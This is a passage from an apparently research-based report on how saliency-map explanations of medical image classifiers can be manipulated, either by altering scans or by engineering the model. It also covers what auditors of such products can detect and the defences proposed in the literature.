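- $\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert$ is the size of the difference between the two maps. It is 0 for identical maps, about 1.41 for perpendicular ones and 2 for exact opposites.
- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, ignoring sign, of the equal-score surface near the images. Curvature is the rate at which the perpendicular direction turns as one moves along the surface. A circle of radius $r$ has a curvature of $1/r$.
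- $d_g(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images that stays on the surface.
- $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the network's weights.

The proof also assumes that the gradient's length stays above some minimum near the images and that this part of the surface is in one piece.

Suppose two images are 0.02 apart along the surface. If the curvature nearby is never more than 1, their maps can differ by at most 0.02, which is too little to notice. The maps could be perpendicular only if the curvature reached at least 1.41/0.02, or about 71, somewhere nearby. A circle with that curvature has a radius of about 0.014.

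The formula gives an upper limit on how far a map can move, so it doesn't show that a map will move that far. The limit rises with curvature, which $\beta$ controls, and this is why smoothing helps to protect a map. It also rises with the distance between two images along the surface. If the surface winds, that distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so images that look the same may still be far apart along it. The theorem covers only gradient maps, although the team's experiments suggested that something similar holds for LRP.

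According to Ghorbani and colleagues, the number of pixels is another part of the explanation. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels has the same gradient for every image, so changing the image can't change its map. If the score is nonlinear, the effects of tiny changes to many pixels can add up. In the simple model they analyse, the possible effect on the gradient grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights are equal and form a vector of length 1, that sum is 10 for an image with 100 values and 388 for one with 150,528. The same change per pixel can then have about 39 times as much effect on the larger image's gradient. In their experiments, maps of very small photographs were harder to disturb than maps of larger ones.

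In that simple model, the change that most disturbs the gradient also has the greatest effect on the score, so nobody could exploit it without affecting the decision. For deeper networks, the researchers used 1,000 small photographs to calculate the direction of change that most disturbs the gradient and the direction that most affects the score. They concluded that the two can be perpendicular, which makes it possible to change the map without changing the decision.

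### From disturbed maps to chosen maps

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They made maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares the network's internal values with those for a reference image. They then altered each photograph to disturb its map as much as possible. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the strongest colours moved to parts of the picture that people would not consider important. They could also choose where the map's focus moved. In a photograph of a truck, they moved it to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image correctly. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

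For comparison, the researchers added random noise that made every pixel 8 levels brighter or darker. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the noise mostly reshuffled importance within small areas and did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, whereas the deliberate changes moved the centre of the whole map. A count of shared top pixels can therefore exaggerate how much a map appears to have changed.

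Explanations that list the most influential training images had the same weakness. The team tested one such method on a classifier for roses and sunflowers. After slight changes to the test images, typically only two of the original top five training images remained in the top five.

Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an image can be changed to produce almost any chosen map. They tested six methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, and Pattern Attribution, which uses patterns learned from the training data. For each method they made 100 changed images. Each time, they took two random photographs and altered one until its map resembled the map of the other. A photograph of a dog ended up with the map of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

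The network gave every changed image the same class as the original. Its probabilities for all the classes also stayed nearly the same, typically differing by about a thousandth. The researchers got comparable results with three other network designs. Neither of these early studies included Grad-CAM or occlusion, and both used everyday photographs.

### Two ways for the map and the decision to part

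Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) studied this question on chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They define two properties that a trustworthy map should have. Sensitivity means that the map changes when a change to the image substantially alters the decision. (In medicine, the word usually means the share of sick patients that a test detects.) Robustness means that the map stays the same when a change to the image doesn't alter the decision. An image changed to move the map but not the decision exploits a lack of robustness. If the map lacks sensitivity, the decision can flip while the map stays the same.

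The team used 191,229 frontal X-rays from Stanford, nearly all for training and tuning; the test set had 202. They trained two convolutional networks to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The seven attribution methods were the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI.

To test sensitivity, they altered each X-ray to flip the decision while keeping the map as close as possible to the original. To test robustness, they altered the X-ray to pull the map towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the decision the same. They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. The table gives the range over both networks and all seven methods.

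| | Sensitivity test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the original X-rays | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUC on the altered X-rays | 0.01–0.05 | 0.88 |
| Similarity of the new map to the original map | 0.76–0.88 | 0.32–0.54 |
| Similarity of the new map to the corner square | not applicable | 0.65–0.94 |

An AUC near zero means the networks ranked almost every healthy patient above every sick one. In one example, the probability of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps from all seven methods remained similar. In the robustness test, Grad-CAM's maps differed most from the originals but matched the square least well. The researchers reached similar conclusions with a network that classified brain tumours on MRI scans.

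A radiologist who uses the map to catch wrong diagnoses gets no warning if the diagnosis flips while the colour stays on a sensible part of the lung. If the map moves and the diagnosis stays, the diagnosis is still right, but the radiologist may look in the wrong place. A dishonest seller could also move the map to hide a shortcut, by pulling the colour from a corner marker onto the chest. Zhang and colleagues pulled it the other way, from the chest towards a corner, but the 2019 experiments used randomly chosen targets and give no reason to think that the seller's task would be harder.

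The team introduced the prediction-saliency correlation to summarise each test in one number. They measured how much the prediction and the map changed for each X-ray, then calculated the correlation between the two changes across the test set. A value of 1 means that large changes in the map go with large changes in the prediction, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The researchers consider anything above 0.5 high. The highest correlation was 0.26 in the sensitivity test and 0.13 in the robustness test, though the abstract gives these as 0.25 and 0.12.

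The low correlations are less surprising than they look, because the researchers altered the X-rays specifically to change the map without changing the decision. Any method vulnerable to such changes would probably score poorly. The correlations describe a worst case and are weak evidence of how the methods perform on ordinary X-rays. The AUCs and map similarities in the table are easier to interpret.

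Running several saliency methods is not a sure defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude from further results that several maps can agree even when none is faithful to the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the alterations. Two radiologists, one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging and one with 2, practised on 150 labelled pairs and then tried to pick out the altered X-ray in 270 new pairs. The more experienced reader was right 121 times (44.8%) and the other 63 times (23.3%). Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so 121 is close to chance, but 63 is far below it. The less experienced reader may have noticed a difference and mistaken the original for the altered image. The researchers suggest that experience helps, but neither reader beat chance, and a clinician at work would have no original for comparison.

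The last test involved a research prototype from a commercial vendor. The team could not see inside it, so they used their own three networks to make altered X-rays and fed these to the prototype. Its average AUC on four conditions fell by 8.6%, while its maps stayed very similar to the originals, with an SSIM above 0.88. This shows that someone without access to a product's internals can worsen its performance somewhat. But the drop was modest, so many of the decisions may have changed little, in which case similar maps were appropriate. The test also covered only sensitivity, so it doesn't show that an outsider could change the prototype's map without changing its decision.

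### Noise, contrast and compression

Saliency maps can change even when nobody is manipulating them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) compared deliberate changes with the kinds of damage that medical images suffer in ordinary use. They used three datasets (skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays), four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and ten attribution methods.

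For the deliberate changes, the researchers altered 100 images per method without changing the decision or shifting any pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255. For the ordinary damage, they altered every test image by reducing its contrast, applying JPEG compression (which makes files smaller by discarding fine detail), or adding speckle noise (a grainy pattern from sensors and electronics).

The table covers the chest X-rays. Except in the last row, each entry is the range, across the four convolutional networks, of the average SSIM between the original and new maps. These networks had an accuracy of 0.94 or 0.95 on undamaged X-rays.

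| | Deliberate change | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.29–0.38 | 0.42–0.57 | 0.28–0.37 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32–0.47 | 0.49–0.74 | 0.27–0.44 | 0.19–0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33–0.65 | 0.73–0.89 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.47–0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64–0.93 | 0.61–0.87 | 0.63–0.91 | 0.62–0.91 |
| Accuracy after the damage | not applicable | 0.89–0.96 | 0.81–0.96 | 0.64–0.73 |

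For the plain gradient, JPEG compression disturbed the maps about as much as a deliberate change did, though the deliberate changes were much too small to see.

The bottom row helps interpret the others, because a faithful map ought to change when damage makes a network change its decision. Speckle noise lowered accuracy so much that the changes in the maps are weak evidence against the attribution methods. Reduced contrast is a fairer test, since accuracy stayed within two percentage points for three of the networks. The clearest case is the VGG16 network under JPEG compression. Its accuracy was 0.96, slightly higher than on the undamaged X-rays, so worse decisions can't explain why the similarity of its maps was only 0.35 for the plain gradient and 0.44 for Integrated Gradients.

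SSIM is strict on speckled maps because it penalises every spot that shifts by a pixel. Repetto and colleagues therefore added a second measure, also from 0 to 1, that averages each pixel with its neighbours before comparing the maps. After deliberate changes to the chest X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.70 to 0.76 on three of the networks, and SmoothGrad scored 0.69 to 0.75. The two methods were about equally stable on those networks by this measure, so much of the plain gradient's poor SSIM probably came from spots changing position. On the fourth network, the plain gradient scored 0.49 and SmoothGrad 0.61. It is hard to judge a score of 0.7 without knowing what two unrelated maps would score.

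The researchers judge SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, though Grad-CAM++ often kept the coloured region in place better against ordinary damage. Among the transformer methods, AttnLRP, a version of LRP, held up very well on retinal scans, where its maps had an SSIM of at least 0.96 after deliberate changes. On chest X-rays its SSIM ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, depending on the network. The other transformer method, LibraGrad, scored 0.27 to 0.39 on the same X-rays. A claim that a product's maps are stable therefore needs to specify the type of image as well as the model and the method. Good scores also show only that one way of searching for damaging changes found little, and a better search might find more.

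A hospital and a vendor may compute different maps of the same scan because one has a compressed copy. The auditor should use the files that the classifier receives in practice and record their format, so that the two sides don't argue over ordinary damage that neither caused.

The problem also affects models that match pictures with text. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) shifted the heatmaps of several versions of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, while changing its predicted probabilities by at most 0.004.

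### Who could alter an image, and why

To move a map, someone has to alter the image before the classifier receives it. This works best with detailed knowledge of the classifier and the attribution method, which the researchers had in the experiments on moving maps. Keeping those details secret gives a product some protection, but not necessarily much. AuntMinnie's *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?* describes a test in which altered images reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 0% when their makers had full access to the model, and to 15.1% when they did not. Those images were designed to change the decision, though, and it is harder to move a map to a chosen place while leaving the decision unchanged.

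The seller of a classifier is in the best position to make such changes, because it knows its model completely and often chooses the images for a demonstration or a regulatory application. If its pneumonia detector relies on a hospital marker, it has a motive to show X-rays on which the map highlights the lungs. According to AuntMinnie, a company running a clinical trial could have a similar motive to change decisions, by altering chest scans so that an algorithm reports a positive result. But a dishonest seller has easier options than changing images one by one, such as searching its archive for scans whose maps already look good, which would leave no alteration to find.

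An outsider would have to get into a hospital's imaging network or corrupt the files on the way to the software, which is feasible. DOTmed's *Researchers used a malware attack* describes a team that broke into a hospital's internal network with permission and added signs of lung cancer to CT scans or removed them. Three radiologists judged 99% of the healthy scans with added cancers to be malignant, and 94% of the patients whose cancers the team had erased from the scans to be healthy. In 2021, UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, reported that University of Pittsburgh researchers had fooled both radiologists and a breast cancer model with falsified mammograms in a simulated attack.

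Both demonstrations changed the apparent diagnosis. An intruder who can do that has little reason to move only a heatmap, and one who wants money can lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks in general. But Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an attack that moves only the map is harder to detect, because the labels stay the same. They give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map moved, the needle could miss the tumour even though the software had correctly reported cancer. An attacker might also want to discredit a sound product by making its maps look absurd.

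There appears to be no published report of anyone altering a real patient's scan to move a saliency map. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) reviews many kinds of attacks on radiology software and discusses patient harm and loss of trust as potential consequences. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because changes made to move a map are hard to see and a hospital that checks only diagnoses would have no reason to look for them.

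For now, a seller altering images for a demonstration is a more realistic concern than a hacker altering them in the imaging network. A buyer can address much of this concern by choosing the scans, taking them directly from the hospital's archive and running them through the product. This prevents the seller from altering the images, but it doesn't protect against a seller who has altered the model.

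## How a changed model can present a misleading map

A changed model can produce misleading maps of any scan, even one the buyer chose. The company under audit usually supplies the model, and it may also supply the software that computes the maps or sell both as one sealed product. It often knows which attribution method the auditor will use and can test its maps in private until they look right.

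A company that controls the map software could make it display a patch of colour over the lungs, whichever parts of the image the model had used. A map can also mislead even when the software works correctly and the auditors run it themselves.

### Three pixels

Imagine a pneumonia detector for images of three pixels. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if a hospital tag is present and 0 if it is not. The other two, $x_2$ and $x_3$, are neighbouring lung pixels that have the same brightness as each other in every real image. The original model relies entirely on the tag and reports pneumonia if the score is above 0.5:

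$$f(x)=x_1$$

Its gradient is (1, 0, 0), so the map exposes the shortcut. The company then replaces it with this model:

$$g(x)=x_1+100(x_2-x_3)$$

In a real image $x_2-x_3$ is 0, so the new term adds nothing and the two models give identical scores. An auditor therefore cannot tell them apart by comparing their scores on real images. But the new gradient is (1, 100, −100), and an ordinary gradient map drops the signs, which leaves (1, 100, 100). Software that scales each map to its highest value shows the lung pixels at full brightness and the tag at 1%, even though the tag still decides every case.

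The gradient is accurate, since brightening $x_2$ alone by 0.01 would raise the score by 1. But that change would produce an off-data input, because the two lung pixels would no longer match. Good behaviour on real images does not constrain how the model behaves on such inputs, and the gradient depends partly on that behaviour.

The table compares the two models on a real image with the tag present and both lung pixels at 0.5.

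| | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map without signs | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 100, 100) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 50, −50) |
| Score after blanking one lung pixel, $x_2$ | 1 | −49 |
| Score after blanking both lung pixels | 1 | 1 |
| Score after blanking the tag | 0 | 0 |

The Integrated Gradients values still add up to 1, as they should, so the usual check on the number of steps doesn't detect the problem. SmoothGrad doesn't help either, because the gradient is the same everywhere and averaging it changes nothing. Occlusion with a patch one pixel wide also highlights the lung.

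Blanking the tag lowers both models' scores from 1 to 0 and changes their decisions, which shows that they rely on the tag. This test works because an X-ray without a tag is still a realistic image, with matching lung pixels. Blanking both lung pixels together also keeps them equal, and shows that the decision doesn't depend on them.

Real lung pixels are never exactly equal, which limits the trick. If they differed by 0.001, the extra term would shift the score by 0.1 and no decisions would change. If they differed by 0.01, it would shift the score by 1, as much as the tag does, and the model would start to make different decisions, so hiding the tag this thoroughly would reduce its accuracy.

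### From three pixels to whole images

The three-pixel images vary in only two ways: the tag is present or absent, and the two lung pixels brighten or darken together. Real images never vary in the remaining direction, in which one lung pixel brightens while the other darkens, so the company can change how the model responds to it without changing the model's outputs on real images. Photographs and scans have far more unused directions, because most combinations of pixel values look like static.

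Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose that images have $D$ pixel values but real images vary in only $d$ independent ways, so that they form a smooth $d$-dimensional surface among all possible images. For any classifier and any target map $h^t$, there is then a second classifier that gives the same score to every real image and has a map $h$ with

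$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(h_i-h^t_i)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

The proof divides the gradient into two parts. The scores on real images fix the $d$ components that run along the surface. The other $D-d$ components are free, so the second classifier can match the target in them exactly. Only the $d$ fixed components can differ from the target. The researchers scale both maps so that every value lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so each squared error is at most 1. The mean squared error over all $D$ components is therefore at most $d/D$.

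If real photographs with 150,528 values each varied in only 1,000 ways (an invented figure), the average squared error would be at most 0.007. The theorem covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and one version of LRP. It proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. It also assumes that images lie on a smooth surface, which is only roughly true of real images.

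Experiments suggest that finding a changed model that presents a misleading map is feasible. Anders and colleagues changed networks that classified small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects so that their saliency maps showed the number 42. The structural similarity between the new maps and the target was around 0.8, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The same changed network produced misleading maps with the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and Integrated Gradients.

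They also give a loan example that works like the three-pixel one. A bank's model relies mainly on the applicant's sex. The bank adds the tax each applicant has paid as an input. In the example, tax is always 40% of income, so a term that measures the difference between tax and 40% of income is zero for every real applicant. Giving that term a large weight leaves the decisions unchanged but makes the explanation highlight income and tax.

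The theory also suggests repairing the map by keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface of real images. In the three-pixel model, the 100 and −100 cancel because lung pixels in real images only rise and fall together, and the map returns to (1, 0, 0). In the experiments, the repair made the original and changed networks' maps look similar. However, it requires an estimate of how real images vary, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small colour photographs.

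### How much accuracy a misleading map costs

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that large networks are vulnerable. They made 24 changed versions of three networks that sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. The original networks chose the right class for 72.4% to 76.1% of the validation photographs. The changed versions were 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points less accurate, about 1.6 on average, and an auditor who had never seen the original would have no reason to notice the drop.

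Some of the changed networks had maps that highlighted the frame of every picture instead of the object. The table shows how often this manipulation worked on 10,000 photographs, judged by a threshold that the researchers set. Each row is a separate network, changed to mislead one saliency method.

| Network | Method targeted | Grad-CAM misled | LRP misled | Gradient misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
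| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

The networks altered to mislead Grad-CAM had little effect on LRP maps, so an auditor who computed both maps would usually see them disagree. But attribution methods often disagree on unmanipulated models too, so disagreement alone would not indicate manipulation. A seller can also alter a model to mislead several methods at once, and one network misled three.

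In another experiment, Heo and colleagues tried to swap the maps for two objects in the same picture, an elephant and a fire engine. They succeeded with VGG19 on about 95% of 200 test pictures when they targeted LRP, but they almost always failed with DenseNet121.

Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, yet it was easy to manipulate here. The two results are consistent because the test checks whether a map depends on the model's weights, and anyone who controls the weights can use that dependence to control the map.

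SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false map from VGG19 meant losing around 10% of the network's top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. Smoothing gave no protection in the three-pixel model, so its effectiveness depends on the network.

The researchers also checked whether a changed network had started to use different parts of the picture. They altered photographs piece by piece, starting with the areas a map ranked highest, and tracked how quickly the prediction weakened. When they used the original network's map, both networks' predictions weakened at almost the same rate, so the changed network still relied on much the same areas. When they used the changed network's own map, its prediction weakened more slowly than when they altered areas at random. An auditor can make this second comparison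 without the original network.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied tabular data rather than images. Their models made decisions about defendants, neighbourhoods and loan applicants based only on race or sex. LIME and SHAP query the model with altered records, many of which resemble no real record. A model can therefore discriminate on real records but not on the altered ones.

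LIME no longer ranked race or sex as the most important feature for 91% to 100% of test records, depending on the dataset, and the changed models made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones. SHAP was more resistant. The changed models displaced race or sex from first place in 84% to 100% of records, but they matched the biased models' decisions only 75% to 91% of the time. Models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP.

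Occlusion has, in principle, a weakness similar to the one Slack and colleagues found, although they did not test images. A model could learn to recognise the grey square used to cover part of an image. An auditor who removes a tag should fill the gap to match its surroundings, or find real scans without a tag.

### When the seller explains its own model

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot do what many people expect of them in law. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the explanation to be informative (such as a developer debugging a model), from adversarial ones, where the person giving it has something to lose (such as a bank that must explain a refusal to a customer who may sue).

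They argue that a provider can pick an explanation that suits it without cheating. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many reasonable ways to summarise its behaviour. The provider chooses the attribution method, its settings, the exact model and, for some methods, the reference data. Each choice can change the explanation, and an outsider has no correct answer to compare it with, so the provider can defend every step.

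The paper illustrates this with two models that predict diabetes and agree on 94% of cases. Their SHAP explanations can differ even when they make the same prediction for a patient. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues then consider an examiner who wants to check the explanations. The examiner must at least be able to submit cases and see the decisions. But anyone who can do that can test the decisions directly, so the supplied explanations are redundant.

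They count medical decision support as largely cooperative, because a company that makes a skin cancer detector works closely with the doctors who use it. That seems right while the company is developing the detector, but less so when it is selling the detector or applying for regulatory approval, because it then gains from a map that looks good.

This argument concerns explanations the seller supplies. An auditor with the model's weights, fresh images and a free choice of method is much harder to mislead. The experiments support this. Networks designed to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps rarely produced misleading LRP maps, models designed to defeat LIME did not defeat SHAP, and SmoothGrad made false maps considerably harder to produce. To mislead such an auditor, the seller would have to prepare for every method the auditor might try and every way of editing the image, without a noticeable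 loss of accuracy.

However, the reply doesn't make a clean map reassuring. Even if the auditor in the three-pixel example had the weights and could choose among several standard methods, the maps would still point to the lung. The number 100 is easy to spot in a one-line formula, but its equivalent would be hard to find among millions of weights. Editing the image to remove the tag does expose the model, and that test requires only the model's outputs. Bordt and colleagues likewise advise examiners to design their own tests and ignore the provider's explanations, even when examiners have the source code and training data.

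The redundancy argument is weaker for images than for loans. An examiner who suspects sex discrimination knows which feature to test, but an auditor of X-rays may not know that a tag matters until a map highlights it, as happened with the horse pictures. A map the auditor computes is therefore still useful for finding features to test. If the map highlights no suspicious area, the auditor has learned little, because a seller with something to hide would have aimed for that result.

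### Outputs, supplied maps and full access

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether a particular edit changes the decision, and how well the model works on new images | Whether the answers come from the model that patients will meet, and which cues to test |
| Outputs and supplied maps | Also whether the highlighted areas affect the score | Whether an honest choice of model and method would give a different map |
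| Full access to the model | Also what several methods show, and how the model responds internally | Whether an untested shortcut exists, and why the company chose this model |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to a system's outputs as the minimum for an audit, because outputs give concrete evidence of how the system behaves. They do so only if the provider treats the auditor like any other user. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider that recognises the auditor's queries may need to alter only a few answers to hide unfairness. A hospital can make its test scans harder to recognise by mixing them with routine work.

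Auditors can also use a system's outputs to estimate which features it relies on. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only real inputs and the system's answers to them, so there are no artificial queries for a model to detect. The method finds the features that best predict those answers, which may not be the features the system used. If the system relies on a hospital tag, for example, a harmless feature that usually appears with the tag would also predict the answers.

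*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service that explains its own decisions to a club bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. The paper proves that a single explanation from such a service cannot show that the service is telling the truth. An auditor who can also submit edited images can at least check whether covering the area highlighted in a supplied map changes the score. If it doesn't, the auditor has reason to distrust the map.

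Cryptography can solve part of the problem. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a company prove, while keeping its model secret, that it used the same model for every input and computed the explanation by an agreed method. This would stop a company from drawing a false map by hand, but not from using the three-pixel trick, because (1, 100, 100) is the correct gradient map of the changed model.

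*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's internals from access to its training data, code and documentation. An auditor needs the internals to compute gradients, and the training data may reveal the shortcut directly, for instance if nearly every pneumonia image has a tag. Companies worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the company's offices or run their calculations through an interface that never releases the weights.

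*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured the value of access in simulated audits. In one task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a classifier's answer to the given input or to a different one. Access to the classifier's internals was decisive, and the early layers helped most. Extra data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating unfairness between groups. The classifiers were small and the developer manipulated answers rather than saliency maps, so the results are only a rough guide to medical software.

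Even with the weights, code and training data, an auditor may not be able to tell how the company arrived at its model. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) distinguish models edited by hand from models cherry-picked from many that the company trained. An edited model can pass any test based on outputs, but an auditor who retrains from the disclosed code and data will find that the result doesn't match. A cherry-picked model passes the retraining check as well, because the company did train it from that code and data and concealed only the other models.

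Chou and colleagues, who studied decisions rather than maps, searched among models whose error was within 1% of a reference model's. They could reverse between 4.6% and 48.5% of individual decisions, depending on the dataset. A seller could search for attractive maps in the same way, since networks of the same design can produce quite different maps when trained separately. The researchers propose requiring a company to register its plan for choosing a model before it starts. They found no such requirement in any of the ten settings they reviewed, which included hiring, credit and insurance but not medical devices. Drug trials already have a similar rule for their statistical analyses.

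## Making maps harder to manipulate, and catching manipulation

A registered plan for choosing a model would not stop anyone from altering a scan or installing a different model after the audit. Other safeguards make the map harder to manipulate or help an auditor detect manipulation. Researchers have concentrated on altered images, and they have tested only some of their defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it.

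### Softening the switch

In the two-pixel model, whose score is the larger of two brightness values, the map jumps because the model switches abruptly from one pixel to the other. The rounded softplus unit makes the switch gradual:

$$f_\beta(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1-x_2)$$

The gradient of this softened model is $(s,\,1-s)$, where

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)}}$$

The table shows the maps for the original image, the changed image, and a third image in which one pixel is much brighter than the other.

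| Softening | Map of (0.51, 0.50) | Map of (0.50, 0.51) | Map of (0.90, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | (0.69, 0.31) |

With β = 1, the changed image moves each value in the map by only 0.005, compared with 1 before. But the map now describes the softened model rather than the one that makes the decisions, as the last column shows. In the image (0.90, 0.10), slightly changing the second pixel has no effect on the original model's score, yet the softened map gives that pixel 31% of the importance. A β of 10 works well for all three images, but a real network has many switches, and a single value of β has to work for all of them.

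SmoothGrad has a similar effect. If the software makes copies of the image (0.51, 0.50) and adds random noise with a typical size of 0.1 to each pixel, the first pixel is still brighter in about 53% of the copies, so the averaged map is about (0.53, 0.47).

Dombrowski and colleagues tested both kinds of smoothing on the photographs they had altered to produce false maps. Lowering β restored the original map for all six attribution methods, and they found that a β of about 1 worked well. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad also restored the original map. Softplus needs only one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

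They then let the attacker target the smoothed map directly. In 100 attempts per method, the false maps generally resembled their targets less than they had without smoothing, although the images had changed by as much or more. This is good evidence that smoothing makes the attack harder, but the smoothed maps still changed to some extent.

The researchers also noticed that strongly smoothed gradient maps looked more like maps from LRP and Guided Backpropagation. This calls for caution, because Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. An auditor who smooths a map should therefore repeat the randomisation test on the smoothed version.

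### Training for stable maps

A developer can avoid the mismatch between map and model by training the model to have stable maps. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a follow-up to the softplus work, proposes three ways to do this, each of which reduces part of the earlier bound on how far a map can move. Weight decay penalises large weights, which the constant in the bound depends on. Building the network with softplus units lowers β. A curvature penalty penalises gradients that change quickly near the training images. All three made the maps harder to manipulate by changing the image.

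Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* that a curvature penalty has the wrong target, because it limits the total change in the map while people look mainly at the highest-ranked pixels. In one of their examples, the map of one changed image was 0.10 away from the original map and kept 92% of its top 50 pixels, while the map of another was only 0.07 away but kept 36%.

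Whether two pixels can swap ranks depends on the gap between their importance scores as well as on how far each score can move. Suppose the scores are 0.30 and 0.28, and a small change to the image can shift each by up to 0.02. The combined shift can reach 0.04, which exceeds the gap of 0.02, so the pixels can swap. If training widens the gap to 0.05, they can't. The researchers' method, R2ET, therefore adds two terms to the training objective, one that rewards large gaps between the top pixels and the rest, and one that penalises curvature.

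They prove that this is equivalent to a form of adversarial training, in which the software repeatedly searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network on the result. R2ET skips the search. With 40 search steps per image, adversarial training takes about 40 times as much computation.

*Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of R2ET on handwritten digits, small photographs, tables of personal data and brain networks. The attacker had full access to the model, and one of the two attacks was suited to this defence because it tried to shrink the gaps that R2ET had widened. R2ET kept the top-ranked features more stable than competing methods did, while retaining accuracy. However, the brain networks were graphs rather than scans, and a classifier of full-size X-rays would be a harder test.

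#### Adversarial training and blurred feature maps

Ordinary adversarial training protects the classifier's decision, but a stable decision does not guarantee a stable map. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) reported that adversarial training did not produce robust maps in their experiments. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it concentrated the importance in gradient maps on fewer pixels and made the maps steadier under random noise. But the maps also changed more relative to the change in the model's raw scores.

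To counter this, the team blurred the network's internal feature maps after its first block of layers and added the blurred maps to the originals. They trained networks with and without this step on pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNette). Map instability in the table is the change in the gradient map relative to the change in the raw scores, so lower is better.

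| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clothes | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, larger photographs | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Map instability, clothes | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Map instability, small photographs | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
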